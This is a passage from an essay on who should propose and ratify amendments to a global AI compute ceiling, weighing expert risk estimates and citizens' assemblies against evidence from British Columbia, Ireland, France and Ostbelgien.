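Whoever picks the experts can also influence p. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting all kinds of events, and only two were specialists in the subject. A panel of forecasters might therefore give a much lower p than a panel of AI safety researchers.

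The people who know most about a risk often have a stake in the activity that creates it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. In 2007, CERN set up a safety group of five physicists, all from its own Theory Division. Many of the experts who know most about the risks of large training runs work for companies that want to carry them out.

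Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that a risk assessment gives the probability of disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose experts calculate a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 2% chance that their argument is flawed and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.21%, twice the threshold, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The paper recommends that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another argues that the danger is real, and that both revise their estimates after criticizing each other's work.

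### The Odyssean process

Another approach is to look for a policy that works whichever expert is right. *The Odyssean Process* (Odyssean Institute, 2023) proposes a method with three components. Experts first look ahead for important trends and uncertainties. A citizens' assembly, of 100 people in the Institute's example, then identifies its values and possible solutions. Modellers help the assembly compare the solutions using decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods that test policies against many possible futures instead of predicting the most likely one. Dutch planners have used such methods to prepare for flooding more than forty years ahead. The assembly makes the final decision, so it has a larger role than Xiyue would give it.

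The process might help with the ceiling. Suppose that raising it only for medical models, with inspectors in the data centre, would bring half the benefit at one two-hundredth of the risk. B would fall to 0.5 and the threshold to about 0.05%, but the highest estimate of p would fall from 5% to 0.025%. That is below the threshold, so raising the ceiling this way would be worthwhile on every expert's figures. The experts would still have to agree that the restrictions cut the risk that much, though testing the inspections could give them some evidence.

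In the comments on the Institute's post, MathiasKB objected that they could not tell what the process was and asked for a concrete problem it could solve. The Institute explained how it might apply to the design of a metro line, but declined to choose too specific a use because it wanted the method to be general. This made it hard for readers to judge whether the process would improve any real decision. JamesN asked for past decisions that had gone through the process, and the Institute replied that nobody had yet combined all three components.

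Another commenter, alexherwix, worried that ordinary people could not check the statistical techniques, so someone who controlled the models could neutralise the assembly. In more traditional deliberation, members understand the whole process and can make sure that nobody manipulates the result. The Institute said that members would deliberate on their own before seeing the experts' findings, and would learn the limits of the models. This protects members' values from the experts' influence, but does little to reveal a bad estimate of p. Alexherwix's suggestion of giving the assembly models from several independent teams seems better, because disagreement between the teams would at least alert members to a problem.

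JamesN also doubted that assemblies suit catastrophic risks. Their well-known successes concern moral questions such as abortion, whereas public involvement in British planning decisions has arguably led to bad outcomes because residents care more about local disruption than wider benefits. The Institute answered that catastrophic risks raise even more moral questions, such as whom to protect first and which dangers are worth accepting. That is a good reason to consult an assembly about B and L, but it doesn't show that members would weigh them well.

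The Odyssean Institute began its first full trial in February 2026 with foresight exercises by experts on AI risk. A UK national citizens' assembly on AI followed and was due to conclude in November.

### Values inside the definitions

Experts cannot estimate p until someone defines a catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions of existential risk already contain contested values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest possible control over nature. An expert who accepted this definition might see a permanent ceiling on computation as a catastrophe in itself, while one who counted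 only extinction might see it as protection against catastrophe.

Vaguer definitions can make the problem harder to see. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Applying this seemingly neutral definition requires deciding what that potential is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

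Expert surveys have a similar problem. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave no more than 1% by 2030. The two surveys probably define catastrophe differently. If an assembly based L on the deaths of a tenth of humanity but took p from a survey about lesser disasters, it would learn nothing from the threshold.

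Even with an agreed definition, p would still depend partly on values. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that society cannot avoid considering values when scientific uncertainty limits its ability to compare policies. For example, a researcher might have to decide whether to discard an alarming result from an unreliable test of a new model. Wrongly discarding it could lead to deaths, while wrongly relying on it could delay medicines. The researcher's view of which error is worse can affect p before the assembly sees it.

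Cremer and Kemp themselves provide much of the best reply. They grant that most people would probably agree humanity should avoid extinction, but would disagree more about which futures are worth protecting. They also recommend studying the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics, and think scientists can do so before the ethical questions are resolved. In their view, risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but precise definitions and openly stated assumptions make it less so.

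The middle position therefore does not require p to be value-free, provided that the assembly makes its choices first. Members would choose the event and the period, such as the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2050, and decide what should happen if experts disagreed about the probability. The experts would then estimate it and publish their assumptions.

That rule could decide the outcome. Suppose five experts estimate p at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.08%, which would allow the amendment, but the average is 1.23%, which would rule it out. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the formula requires the average, because the expected loss rises in proportion to p. Someone who thinks the expert at 5% is wrong might prefer the median. Statisticians can explain the difference, but how cautious to be about a lone pessimist is partly a question of values.

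Experts would still have much of the power to propose. A panel that wanted a higher ceiling could report a p of 0.09% and present the amendment as what the assembly's own threshold required. Cremer and Kemp would give citizens more control. They want recommendations to pass through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens. Members could then turn down an amendment if they distrusted the estimate behind it. But they could not propose a better one if, as on Frazier's Council, they could only choose among other people's drafts.

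## The case against giving the power to people chosen by lot

However an assembly divides its work with experts, almost none of the billions of people who would have to live under the AI-enforced limits would have sat in it. Several objections start from this fact, and most of them come from writing about national democracy.

### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members of an assembly learn and change their minds together, but the rest of the public doesn't take part, so the members may end up with views that most of the public rejects. Asking the public to accept their verdict anyway is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference.

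In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, Lafont (2020) defined blind deference more exactly. People defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would choose themselves if they had thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about AI doesn't if she backs a party that she has reason to think shares her values. Someone who trusts an assembly because it usually gets the right answer has a good reason to defer, but Lafont still calls this blind because the right answer might conflict with that person's own interests and values.

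Supporters of assemblies reply that a random sample resembles the public, so its majority probably wants what an informed public would want. Lafont answers that unless the members are unanimous, outsiders have no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. This seems wrong as a matter of probability. Suppose 80 of 100 members vote to keep the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the members would have had roughly an 80% chance of voting to keep it too after the same four days. If only 52 had voted to keep it, she could infer almost nothing about how she would have voted. Lafont herself accepts that deferring to a majority isn't blind if people do it because it will most often get them the outcome they want.

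Lafont's objection is much stronger for people who know what sets them apart. If only a larger medical model might cure a child's disease, the child's mother has good reason to think she would have been among the 20%. Lafont adds that people care more about what is at stake when they lose than about how often they lose. The 80% figure is also too precise, because people who volunteer for assemblies differ from everyone else in ways that quotas miss.

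These objections apply mainly to assemblies that have the final say. Lafont opposes power that bypasses the public, but she accepts other kinds. She praises a design by Ronald Van Crombrugge in which citizens choose the proposals, an assembly examines them, and the ones that survive go to parliament. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, makes the related reply to Lafont that if an elected house must also consider what an assembly passes, the public gets a chance to scrutinise it.

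Most of the objection doesn't apply to an assembly that only proposes a new ceiling, because nobody has to accept the proposal. But if only the assembly can propose changes, its decisions not to propose one bind everyone. Voters in a referendum might also copy the assembly without looking at its reasons. Lafont imagines a measure that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because passive citizens followed the assembly, which makes its opponents look far fewer than they are. If ratification required two thirds, the measure would pass only because of those copied votes.

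Lafont has since written a book against government by lottery with the political theorist Nadia Urbinati. According to *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review of the book by Pénigaud de Mourgues, they find it unsatisfactory for citizens to set the agenda without also ratifying the result. They would let citizens initiate and ratify certain measures, while an assembly selects and amends what goes on the ballot. Medical researchers could then collect signatures for a ceiling of 10²⁵, the assembly could add a requirement for inspectors, and the public would vote on the amended version. The assembly could still improve a draft, but it would no longer choose its own subjects.

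Pénigaud de Mourgues also observed two French assemblies, on climate and on the end of life. Most members of the climate assembly who answered a questionnaire said they represented only themselves or people like them. Members often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds. This is also a problem for Lafont's own position, because she wants assemblies to give the public reasons for and against a policy. An assembly on the ceiling would have to record its reasons as it went along.

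### An experiment during lockdown

*Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) reports an experiment on whether outsiders go along with an assembly's advice, conducted in April 2020 with 2,088 people in the United States and Britain. Everyone read a realistic news item saying that the government had extended the COVID-19 lockdown until 15 May. About a quarter read nothing about how the government had decided. Others read either that it had followed a recommendation from a committee of politicians or that it had held an online public consultation. The rest read that it had followed the recommendation of a citizens' assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen people, who had spent five days weighing evidence with medical experts and economists.

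The assembly recommended and the government decided, which is close to the split between proposer and ratifier. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to comply with the lockdown for as long as necessary. The figures below for particular groups are predictions from a statistical model.

| Participants | No explanation | After an assembly's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.76 | 8.56 |
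| Lowest trust in assemblies | 7.91 | 7.09 |
| Highest trust in assemblies | 9.36 | 9.61 |
| Least support for strong government in a crisis | 6.26 | 5.46 |

The overall difference of about 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. When Muradova and Suiter adjusted for factors such as age and fear of the virus, the difference became statistically significant, but the committee of politicians had almost the same effect. They had also predicted that people who wanted strong government would react worst to the assembly, and found the opposite. One explanation they suggest is that people who dislike orders from above don't want to be led by a group of other citizens either, especially when they could not take part.

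None of these effects is large, and the study had several weaknesses. The participants had signed up to an online survey platform, and were younger and better educated than the public. They reported what they were willing to do, which may differ from what they did. Average willingness was already so high that an assembly could have raised it only slightly, and the groups at the extremes may have been too small to give reliable results. The findings may not apply in calmer times. Muradova and Suiter cite Dutch experiments by Werner and Marien, in which hearing about an assembly made people more willing to accept contentious decisions, even when they had lost.

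There is therefore little reason to expect an assembly to win people over to an emergency cut in the ceiling. Public support matters even if a guardian enforces the ceiling, because a lower ceiling makes hidden data centres harder to find, so the guardian depends more on people reporting them. Muradova and Suiter, like Xiyue, suggest using assemblies before a crisis to plan for it, or afterwards to review what happened.

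### Groups that outlast a panel

Critics who follow the philosopher John Dewey object that most assemblies disband once they have reported. In their view, democracy depends on lasting groups such as parties, churches, unions and campaigns. People work out what they want mainly by belonging to these groups, where members and leaders keep changing one another's views, and seldom by studying a question from scratch. Because the groups face the same opponents repeatedly, they can accept a defeat knowing they may win next time, and they learn to make compromises that last. A panel of strangers may agree sooner, but after it disbands nobody is left to defend or repair the agreement.

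One example is the American dispute over an algorithm that decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, rural groups and child-care providers. Its members disagreed bitterly when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but they stayed together because their leaders had met regularly for years. In 2023 they helped win a large package of social legislation from a state senate with a one-vote majority.

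An assembly that raised the ceiling for medical models would have no such staying power. If companies began to abuse the exemption two years later, the assembly would have disbanded, but the companies' lobbyists would still be at work. A permanent assembly with overlapping terms would help, and the critics accept that longer-lived assemblies would probably do better. But as with Frazier's two-year Council, longer terms also give lobbyists more time to reach the members.

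Lasting groups also have drawbacks as proposers. The people whom a future catastrophe would kill cannot organise as kidney patients can, because they don't know who they are and many of them may not have been born. If only established groups could propose amendments, AI companies would have a large advantage because they are already organised. A decade is also too long to wait for a tighter limit. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after ten years what once took about 59,000 times as much computation.

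The objection is convincing against replacing ordinary politics with panels, but an assembly that only proposes changes to one set of rules would replace very little of it. Patients' associations and groups worried about AI could still submit drafts to the assembly, question its conclusions in public and campaign over ratification, and they would provide the institutional memory that the assembly lacks.

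### Nobody chosen by lot can commit a state

International rules generally bind only the states that consent to them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment doesn't bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty says otherwise. A government can give this consent because other states recognise it as speaking for its country, but they don't recognise an assembly chosen by lot in that way.

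People chosen by lot also cannot claim authority on the ground that they resemble the public. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who is sympathetic to experiments with assemblies, asks who would ever say, "You must obey me, because I am like you". In his view, a body chosen by lot has no right to govern and could get its authority only from the consent of citizens. A national assembly can get authority from a parliament that adopts its recommendations, or from a referendum. A world assembly could do neither at present, and it could be as little known as the Global Assembly of 2021.

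But proposing an amendment doesn't commit anyone. States could agree once, in the treaty that set up the guardian, to consider whatever the assembly proposed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already lets countries outside its Executive Council recommend amendments, and extending that right to an assembly would take no power from any state. The treaty would need to oblige the Council to vote on each proposal by a deadline, since otherwise the Council could ignore them.

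The need for consent causes much more trouble at ratification. If 190 states each had an independent 99% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 15%. Under some treaties, states avoid this problem by consenting in advance. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind even the states that voted against them. A similar rule could let states cut the ceiling to 10²³ without unanimous consent.

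A state that cannot accept the result can withdraw from the Montreal Protocol. It presumably could not withdraw from a guardian, which would be useless if any country could leave and start a large training run. The objection is therefore more serious for the guardian itself than for the assembly, because a machine that enforced limits on states that had never agreed to them would lack their consent no matter who proposed its amendments.

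### Survival and democratic procedure

All these objections assume that decisions about the ceiling should be democratic. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, question whether justice requires democracy when human survival is at stake. They start from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thought these imaginary people, whom he called the parties in the original position, would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office.

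Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to. They must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and nobody would want their ancestors to have followed principles that led to extinction. The parties would therefore care a great deal about existential risk. They would also know, as general facts about democracy, that most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to think about it carefully, and that politicians favour benefits that arrive before the next election. Existential risks tend to be remote, improbable and complicated, and such voters and politicians handle risks of that kind badly. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have a significant reason to drop democracy as a requirement of justice, though other considerations might outweigh it.

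One could object that today's democracies are richer and less prone to famine than today's dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions may explain the difference, and that most existing alternatives to democracy are authoritarian regimes, which they don't defend. They would keep every other right on Rawls's list, such as freedom of conscience.

The argument doesn't support giving experts control of the ceiling. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who must bet on a series of horse races without time to inspect the field. He sees one horse limp past with three legs in casts, so he has reason to doubt that it will win every race, but he still doesn't know which horse to back. They therefore recommend experimenting with different political systems, including ones that give more power to well-informed people, ones that choose rulers by lottery, and mixtures of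 the two.

Porter and Gibbons consider six reforms meant to make democracies plan further ahead. They suspect that randomly selected chambers and chambers with a mandate to represent future generations would do the most to counter ignorance and irrationality, because members could hear from experts and deliberate. They worry that these bodies would have mostly advisory powers, and that a body that screened out the least informed people might do even better. Having only advisory powers is less of a drawback for an assembly whose role is to propose amendments.

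Experimenting with a guardian would be difficult, however. Countries can try different constitutions side by side, but a worldwide ceiling has only one mandate, and nobody can learn from a mistake that ends in extinction. Porter and Gibbons accept that researchers cannot observe directly which systems prevent such catastrophes, and suggest judging each system by how well it makes informed, long-term decisions in general. Researchers could give the same question about the ceiling to an expert panel, a parliamentary committee and a citizens' assembly, and compare their drafts before any of them had real power.

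Their definition of an existential catastrophe also includes permanent oppression from which humanity could never recover. If a small group of experts controlled a guardian and nobody could overrule them, they might bring about such oppression. Anyone concerned about survival therefore has reason to worry about who can amend the mandate as well as where it sets the ceiling.

### Rival proposers

Critics of assemblies still need somebody to propose amendments. The main alternatives all have serious weaknesses.

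| Proposer | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Knowledge of what larger training runs might do | No special authority over how much risk others should bear |
| National governments | The power to commit their countries | Rivals will suspect them of seeking an advantage in the AI race |
| Elected parliament | Members whom voters can remove | Elections reward short-term benefits, and no parliament represents the world |
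| Mass petition | A way for outsiders to raise neglected issues | People can sign without studying the question, and money buys signature campaigns |

Giving the power to an expert commission would also require blind deference. Lafont rejects shortcuts through experts as well as lotteries, because a panel of AI researchers may value scientific progress more than the public does. Elected parliaments reduce this problem, since voters can choose a party whose values they share. But Alexander Guerrero spends the first half of his book *Lottocracy* on the failures of electoral democracy and then defends an alternative based on random selection, according to a review by Greene (2026), *Lottocracy*.

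Combining a petition with an assembly, as in Van Crombrugge's design, avoids some of these problems. The signatures show that people outside the assembly want a change, and the assembly's members then study it, which the signatories may not have done. Such a system may still be hard to get adopted. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill on citizens' assemblies in what Lafont calls quite ideal conditions, and she blames politicians' reluctance to share power.

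States could also let several bodies propose amendments. An assembly could then no longer keep the ceiling at 10²⁴ by proposing nothing, but a company that wanted to raise it to 10²⁵ would need to get only the most easily persuaded body to put that change to a vote.

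## Do assembly proposals become law? Ireland, British Columbia and France

The right to propose an amendment has little effect if nobody has to act on the proposal. Governments have ignored assemblies' recommendations, rewritten them, or set conditions for approval that the recommendations narrowly failed to meet. None of these assemblies dealt with a limit on AI, but an amendment to the computing ceiling would go through the same steps. Somebody sets a question, an assembly answers it, somebody turns the answer into a legal text, and a ratifier accepts or rejects that text.

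### A 60% rule in British Columbia

In 1996 the Liberal Party of British Columbia, a Canadian province, won more votes than the New Democratic Party (NDP) but lost the election under first past the post, in which each district elects the candidate with the most votes. The Liberal leader, Gordon Campbell, promised a citizens' assembly on the voting system. In 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats under the same system, and Campbell still kept his promise.

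Ratner recounts in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that a lottery picked 160 members, including a man and a woman from every district. Over most of 2004, they studied voting systems, then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions, and then deliberated over six weekends. They wanted a system that matched seats to votes, kept strong local representation and gave voters more choice.

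The assembly had narrowed the choice to two voting systems. Under mixed member proportional representation (MMP), voters elect local members, and parties receive extra seats to bring their share of seats into line with their share of the vote. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district has several seats and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite has more votes than needed to win, or is eliminated, the vote passes to the next choice. At the hearings, most speakers who wanted change preferred MMP, but the assembly's members chose STV by 123 votes to 31. They then voted 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post, and 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the province.

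The government's terms had already influenced this choice by fixing the legislature at 79 seats, which left little room for the extra seats that MMP needs, and the members voted before they had finished designing an MMP system. Ratner suspected that this kept them from judging the alternatives freely. A treaty could similarly limit what an assembly can do to the ceiling, for instance by letting it change the number but not add exemptions.

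The government also set the threshold for approval. The result would bind it only if at least 60% of valid votes were in favour, with a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. In May 2005 STV won majorities in 77 districts but failed with 57.69% of the vote, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005).

Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, argues that the 60% rule had no compelling precedent, and reports that many observers saw it as Campbell's concession to opponents in the cabinet. Testimony published on openparliament.ca called the rule "unnecessarily high and arbitrary". The Liberals had won their 77 seats in 2001 with 57% of the vote. They could have introduced STV even though the vote fell short of 60%, as the assembly's research director had told members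 beforehand, but they scheduled a second referendum.

### Why support collapsed by 2009

Support for STV fell to 39.1% in the second vote, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. Opponents concluded that voters had learned how STV worked and disliked it. Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009) tested this in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, using surveys from both campaigns, and found little evidence for it. Voters knew little more than before, answering an average of 2.5 out of 6 questions correctly. Knowledge made no difference to Liberal voters' views of STV, and other voters liked it better the more they knew.

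Support for STV fell most among Liberal voters, from about half in 2005 to one in five in 2009. Among NDP and Green voters, it fell by less than five points. The Liberals won about 46% of the vote in 2005, so a 30-point drop among their voters would account for about 14 points of the 18.6-point fall in total support. Liberal voters had also become more supportive of strong single-party governments while their own party was running one.

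Carty and colleagues add that the assembly had lost nearly all its influence on voters by 2009. They could account for about two-thirds of the fall, and suspected that the new wording of the ballot question explained some of the rest. The 2005 ballot asked whether to adopt the system the assembly "recommended", while the 2009 ballot offered a choice between the existing system and one the assembly had merely "proposed".

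Pilon puts more weight on manipulation by politicians. The government spent $5.5 million on the assembly but allotted only $800,000 to publicise the first referendum, and it later changed the ballot question. Pilon's other explanation better explains why far fewer people voted for STV in 2009 than in 2005. After two lopsided elections, supporters of both main parties had reason to fear the old system in 2005, and they lost that fear once normal competition returned. The 60% rule explains why STV failed in 2005 but not why its vote later fell. A lack of public money doesn't explain the fall either, because the government gave each campaign $500,000 in 2009.

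The first result may need the most explaining. An assembly in Ontario recommended MMP, but only 37% of voters supported it in 2007. British Columbia held a third referendum in 2018, this time without an assembly, and 38.7% voted for proportional representation. *The 2018 BC Referendum on Electoral Reform* (Cameron, Dias and Ejeckam, 2019) cites a poll taken afterwards in which 76% agreed that any future proposals should involve an independent, non-partisan citizens' body. Yet STV had done no better in 2009, when voters had largely forgotten the assembly that recommended it.

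Governments that ratify changes to the ceiling might behave like the Liberal voters. A country that doesn't know whether it will lead or trail in AI has a reason to accept a rule that is fair to both leading and trailing countries, but it loses that reason once it is clearly ahead. An assembly's proposal would probably do best if governments voted before they knew who would gain from it.

### Did voters trust the assembly because its members were ordinary people?

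Most people who voted in 2005 knew little about STV. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, argue that many of these voters used the assembly as a guide. Their argument draws on surveys by Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberation, information, and trust*. About three-fifths of voters were what the surveyors called distrustful populists, who mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves. A better-educated group also cared whether the members had become competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes.

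This is only a correlation, since people who already wanted reform may have paid more attention to the assembly. Warren and Gastil see the 2009 result as further support, because the public had forgotten the assembly by then. But too much else had changed by 2009 for the comparison to be conclusive.

They also describe an experiment from Oregon, which is better evidence of cause and effect. Oregon brings together panels of about 24 voters, chosen almost at random, to study a ballot measure for several days and write a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 one panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences. In an online survey, two-thirds of people who hadn't seen the panel's page favoured the measure, compared with 40% of those who had read the page.

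The page contained arguments as well as a verdict, so readers may have responded to the reasons rather than to the people who gave them. Reading it also made people less certain how to vote and more inclined to look for more information, which somewhat eases Lafont's worry about blind deference. But if governments ratified changes to the ceiling, they would have their own experts and would need such a guide much less than voters do.

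### Ireland's six referendums

Irish constitutional amendments need only a simple majority in a referendum, so Ireland has no equivalent of the rule that stopped STV. The Convention on the Constitution met from December 2012 to February 2014. It had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, according to a background note from the later Citizens' Assembly (2023). It spent one weekend on each topic except electoral reform. Staff drafted the ballot paper on Saturday night, and members discussed the wording and voted on Sunday morning. The Citizens' Assembly that followed in 2016 had no politicians as members and spent five weekends on abortion.

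Six referendums have grown out of this work, and in several of them the government changed what the members had recommended.

| Referendum | What the members recommended | What the government asked voters to approve | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates, May 2015 | A lower minimum age | A minimum age of 21 instead of 35 | 26.9% |
| Marriage, May 2015 | A duty on parliament to provide for same-sex marriage | A right of two people to marry regardless of sex | 62.1% |
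| Abortion, May 2018 | A clause letting parliament legislate, in place of the existing article | Much the same | 66.4% |
| Blasphemy, October 2018 | A ban on inciting religious hatred, in place of the offence of blasphemy | Removal of the offence, with no replacement | 64.9% |
| Family, March 2024 | Protection for families not based on marriage | Recognition of families based on "other durable relationships" | 32.3% |
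| Care, March 2024 | A duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the community | A duty to "strive" to support care within families | 26.1% |

On marriage, 79% of the Convention's members voted for change, and 78% chose to have the constitution require parliament to legislate for same-sex marriage rather than only allow it to. The Irish Times' *Same-sex marriage poll needed, says Constitution body* reported at the time that the government had promised to respond to the Convention's recommendations within four months. The government accepted this one, and voters approved the change about two years after the Convention's vote. Having politicians as members may have helped, since they could defend the idea in parliament, but a single case cannot establish that.

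The route to legal abortion was more complicated. Article 40.3.3 of the constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. In April 2017 members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the article in full, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. They were divided on what should happen next. 56% wanted to replace or amend the article rather than delete it, and 57% wanted a clause explicitly letting parliament decide the law, according to Laffoy (2017), *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy*. A different draw of members could easily have reversed these narrow majorities. The assembly also recommended allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, according to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions*.

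The proposal then went to a special committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The committee preferred to remove the article, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). The government returned to a version close to the assembly's, and the lower house passed it by 110 votes to 32 before the referendum. If the assembly had applied DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80%, it would have reported only that the article should not stay as it was, and politicians would have had to decide the rest themselves.

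### Recommendations that never reached voters

These referendums covered only some of the Convention's recommendations. By May 2015, fifteen months after the Convention last met, the government had rejected 5 recommendations and had not yet responded to 15 others. *Outcome of the Irish Constitutional Convention* (politicalreform.ie, 2015), the source of these figures, lists 40 recommendations, while the official note counts 38.

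Strong support within the Convention did not guarantee government action. The government rejected a public say in nominating presidential candidates, which 94% of members wanted, and had not answered a call for parliamentary reform that 99% supported. It also refused to let citizens use petitions to influence parliament's agenda and call referendums, an idea with 83% support that would have let citizens compete with the government as proposers. Yet it held a referendum on changing the minimum age for presidential candidates, which members had backed by only 50% to 47%.

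The government eventually responded to all of the Convention's reports, according to the Citizens' Assembly's note, but a response can be a refusal or a promise of further study. Of the 18 recommendations that needed a constitutional amendment, only four had led to a referendum by March 2024, and voters had approved two. Even an uncontroversial idea could take years to become law. In 2013, 97% of members wanted an independent electoral commission, but parliament did not legislate for one until 2022.

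### The defeats of 2024

Ireland's 1937 constitution refers to women's life and mothers' duties in the home. In 2013, 88% of the Convention's members voted against leaving that passage unchanged. The government set up a task force, and in 2021 a new Citizens' Assembly on gender equality proposed requiring the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care. According to the Oireachtas' *Unfinished Democracy* (2022), a parliamentary committee then drafted wording to carry out the assembly's constitutional recommendations. The government replaced this wording with its own, which weakened the duty and left out care in the wider community.

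Voters rejected both amendments, with 67.7% voting No on family and 73.9% on care (The Journal, *Family and Care referendums defeated by huge margins*, 2024). The care amendment lost in all 39 constituencies and drew the highest No vote in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*, 2024). The previous record was 73.1%, in the 2015 vote on the age of presidential candidates. The two most heavily defeated proposals in Irish referendum history both began with recommendations from citizens chosen by lot.

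The blasphemy referendum is evidence against blaming the care defeat on the government's rewriting. The government dropped half of what the Convention had recommended on blasphemy, and nearly two-thirds of voters still approved the change. The content of the amendments may be a better explanation. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) points out that the constitution clearly blocked immediate legal reforms in 2015 and 2018, whereas the 2024 amendments were more abstract. A duty to "strive" to support families would have given carers little they could rely on.

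The reasons voters gave are consistent with this. In an exit poll described in The Conversation's *Irish families have changed*, No voters cited mistrust in government and a lack of clarity, even though all the major parties had backed the amendments. An expert interviewed in CIVICUS's *The referendums failed* estimated that about 20% of voters would have voted No whatever the wording, and noted that many others had voted Yes in 2015 and 2018. Voters never got to vote on the assembly's version, which might have done better because it promised carers more, or worse because it would have cost more.

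### France's promise to apply no filter

President Emmanuel Macron made a much bolder promise to the Citizens' Convention for Climate, which he set up after mass protests against a fuel tax. He told its 150 members that he would submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or put them directly into regulations. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they wrote 149 proposals, and lawyers helped them put many into legal language.

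The promise had no legal force. Macron soon rejected three proposals, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and accepted the other 146. Ministries then wrote their own bill, which became the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021. The members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the act set the limit at two and a half hours. They had also wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a serious crime, but parliament created a lesser offence.

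Macron tried to hold a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution. Both houses of parliament first had to agree on the same text. The Senate objected to the word "guarantees", which it feared would create too strong a duty, and the government gave up the plan in July 2021.

These changes explain why people disagree about how much of the Convention's work France adopted. Counting everything that Macron accepted gives 146 out of 149, or 98%. In spring 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre counted only proposals that had survived unaltered, and got about 10%. The limit on flights counts as adopted only by the first method, and anyone who allows for partial adoption has to decide how much a weaker limit should count. A simple tally also gives a minor measure as much weight as one that would cut emissions substantially.

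Partial adoption could be especially dangerous for the computing ceiling. Suppose an assembly proposes raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP for medical models only, with inspectors in the data centre, and officials remove the inspectors before ratification. Most of the proposal has survived, but the inspectors may have been the reason the assembly thought the higher ceiling was safe.

### A permanent council in Ostbelgien

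The French members could do little about the changes except protest. At a final session in February 2021 they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their proposals. In 2019 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, created a permanent citizens' council that can keep up the pressure for longer. Its 24 members are chosen by lot and serve for 18 months. Some are replaced every six months, so the council is never entirely new.

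The council picks a subject but leaves policy recommendations to a separate citizens' assembly, also chosen by lot, which it calls to study the subject. Parliament still makes the laws, but it has to discuss the assembly's recommendations in public and give reasons for any it rejects. The council tracks what happens to the recommendations.

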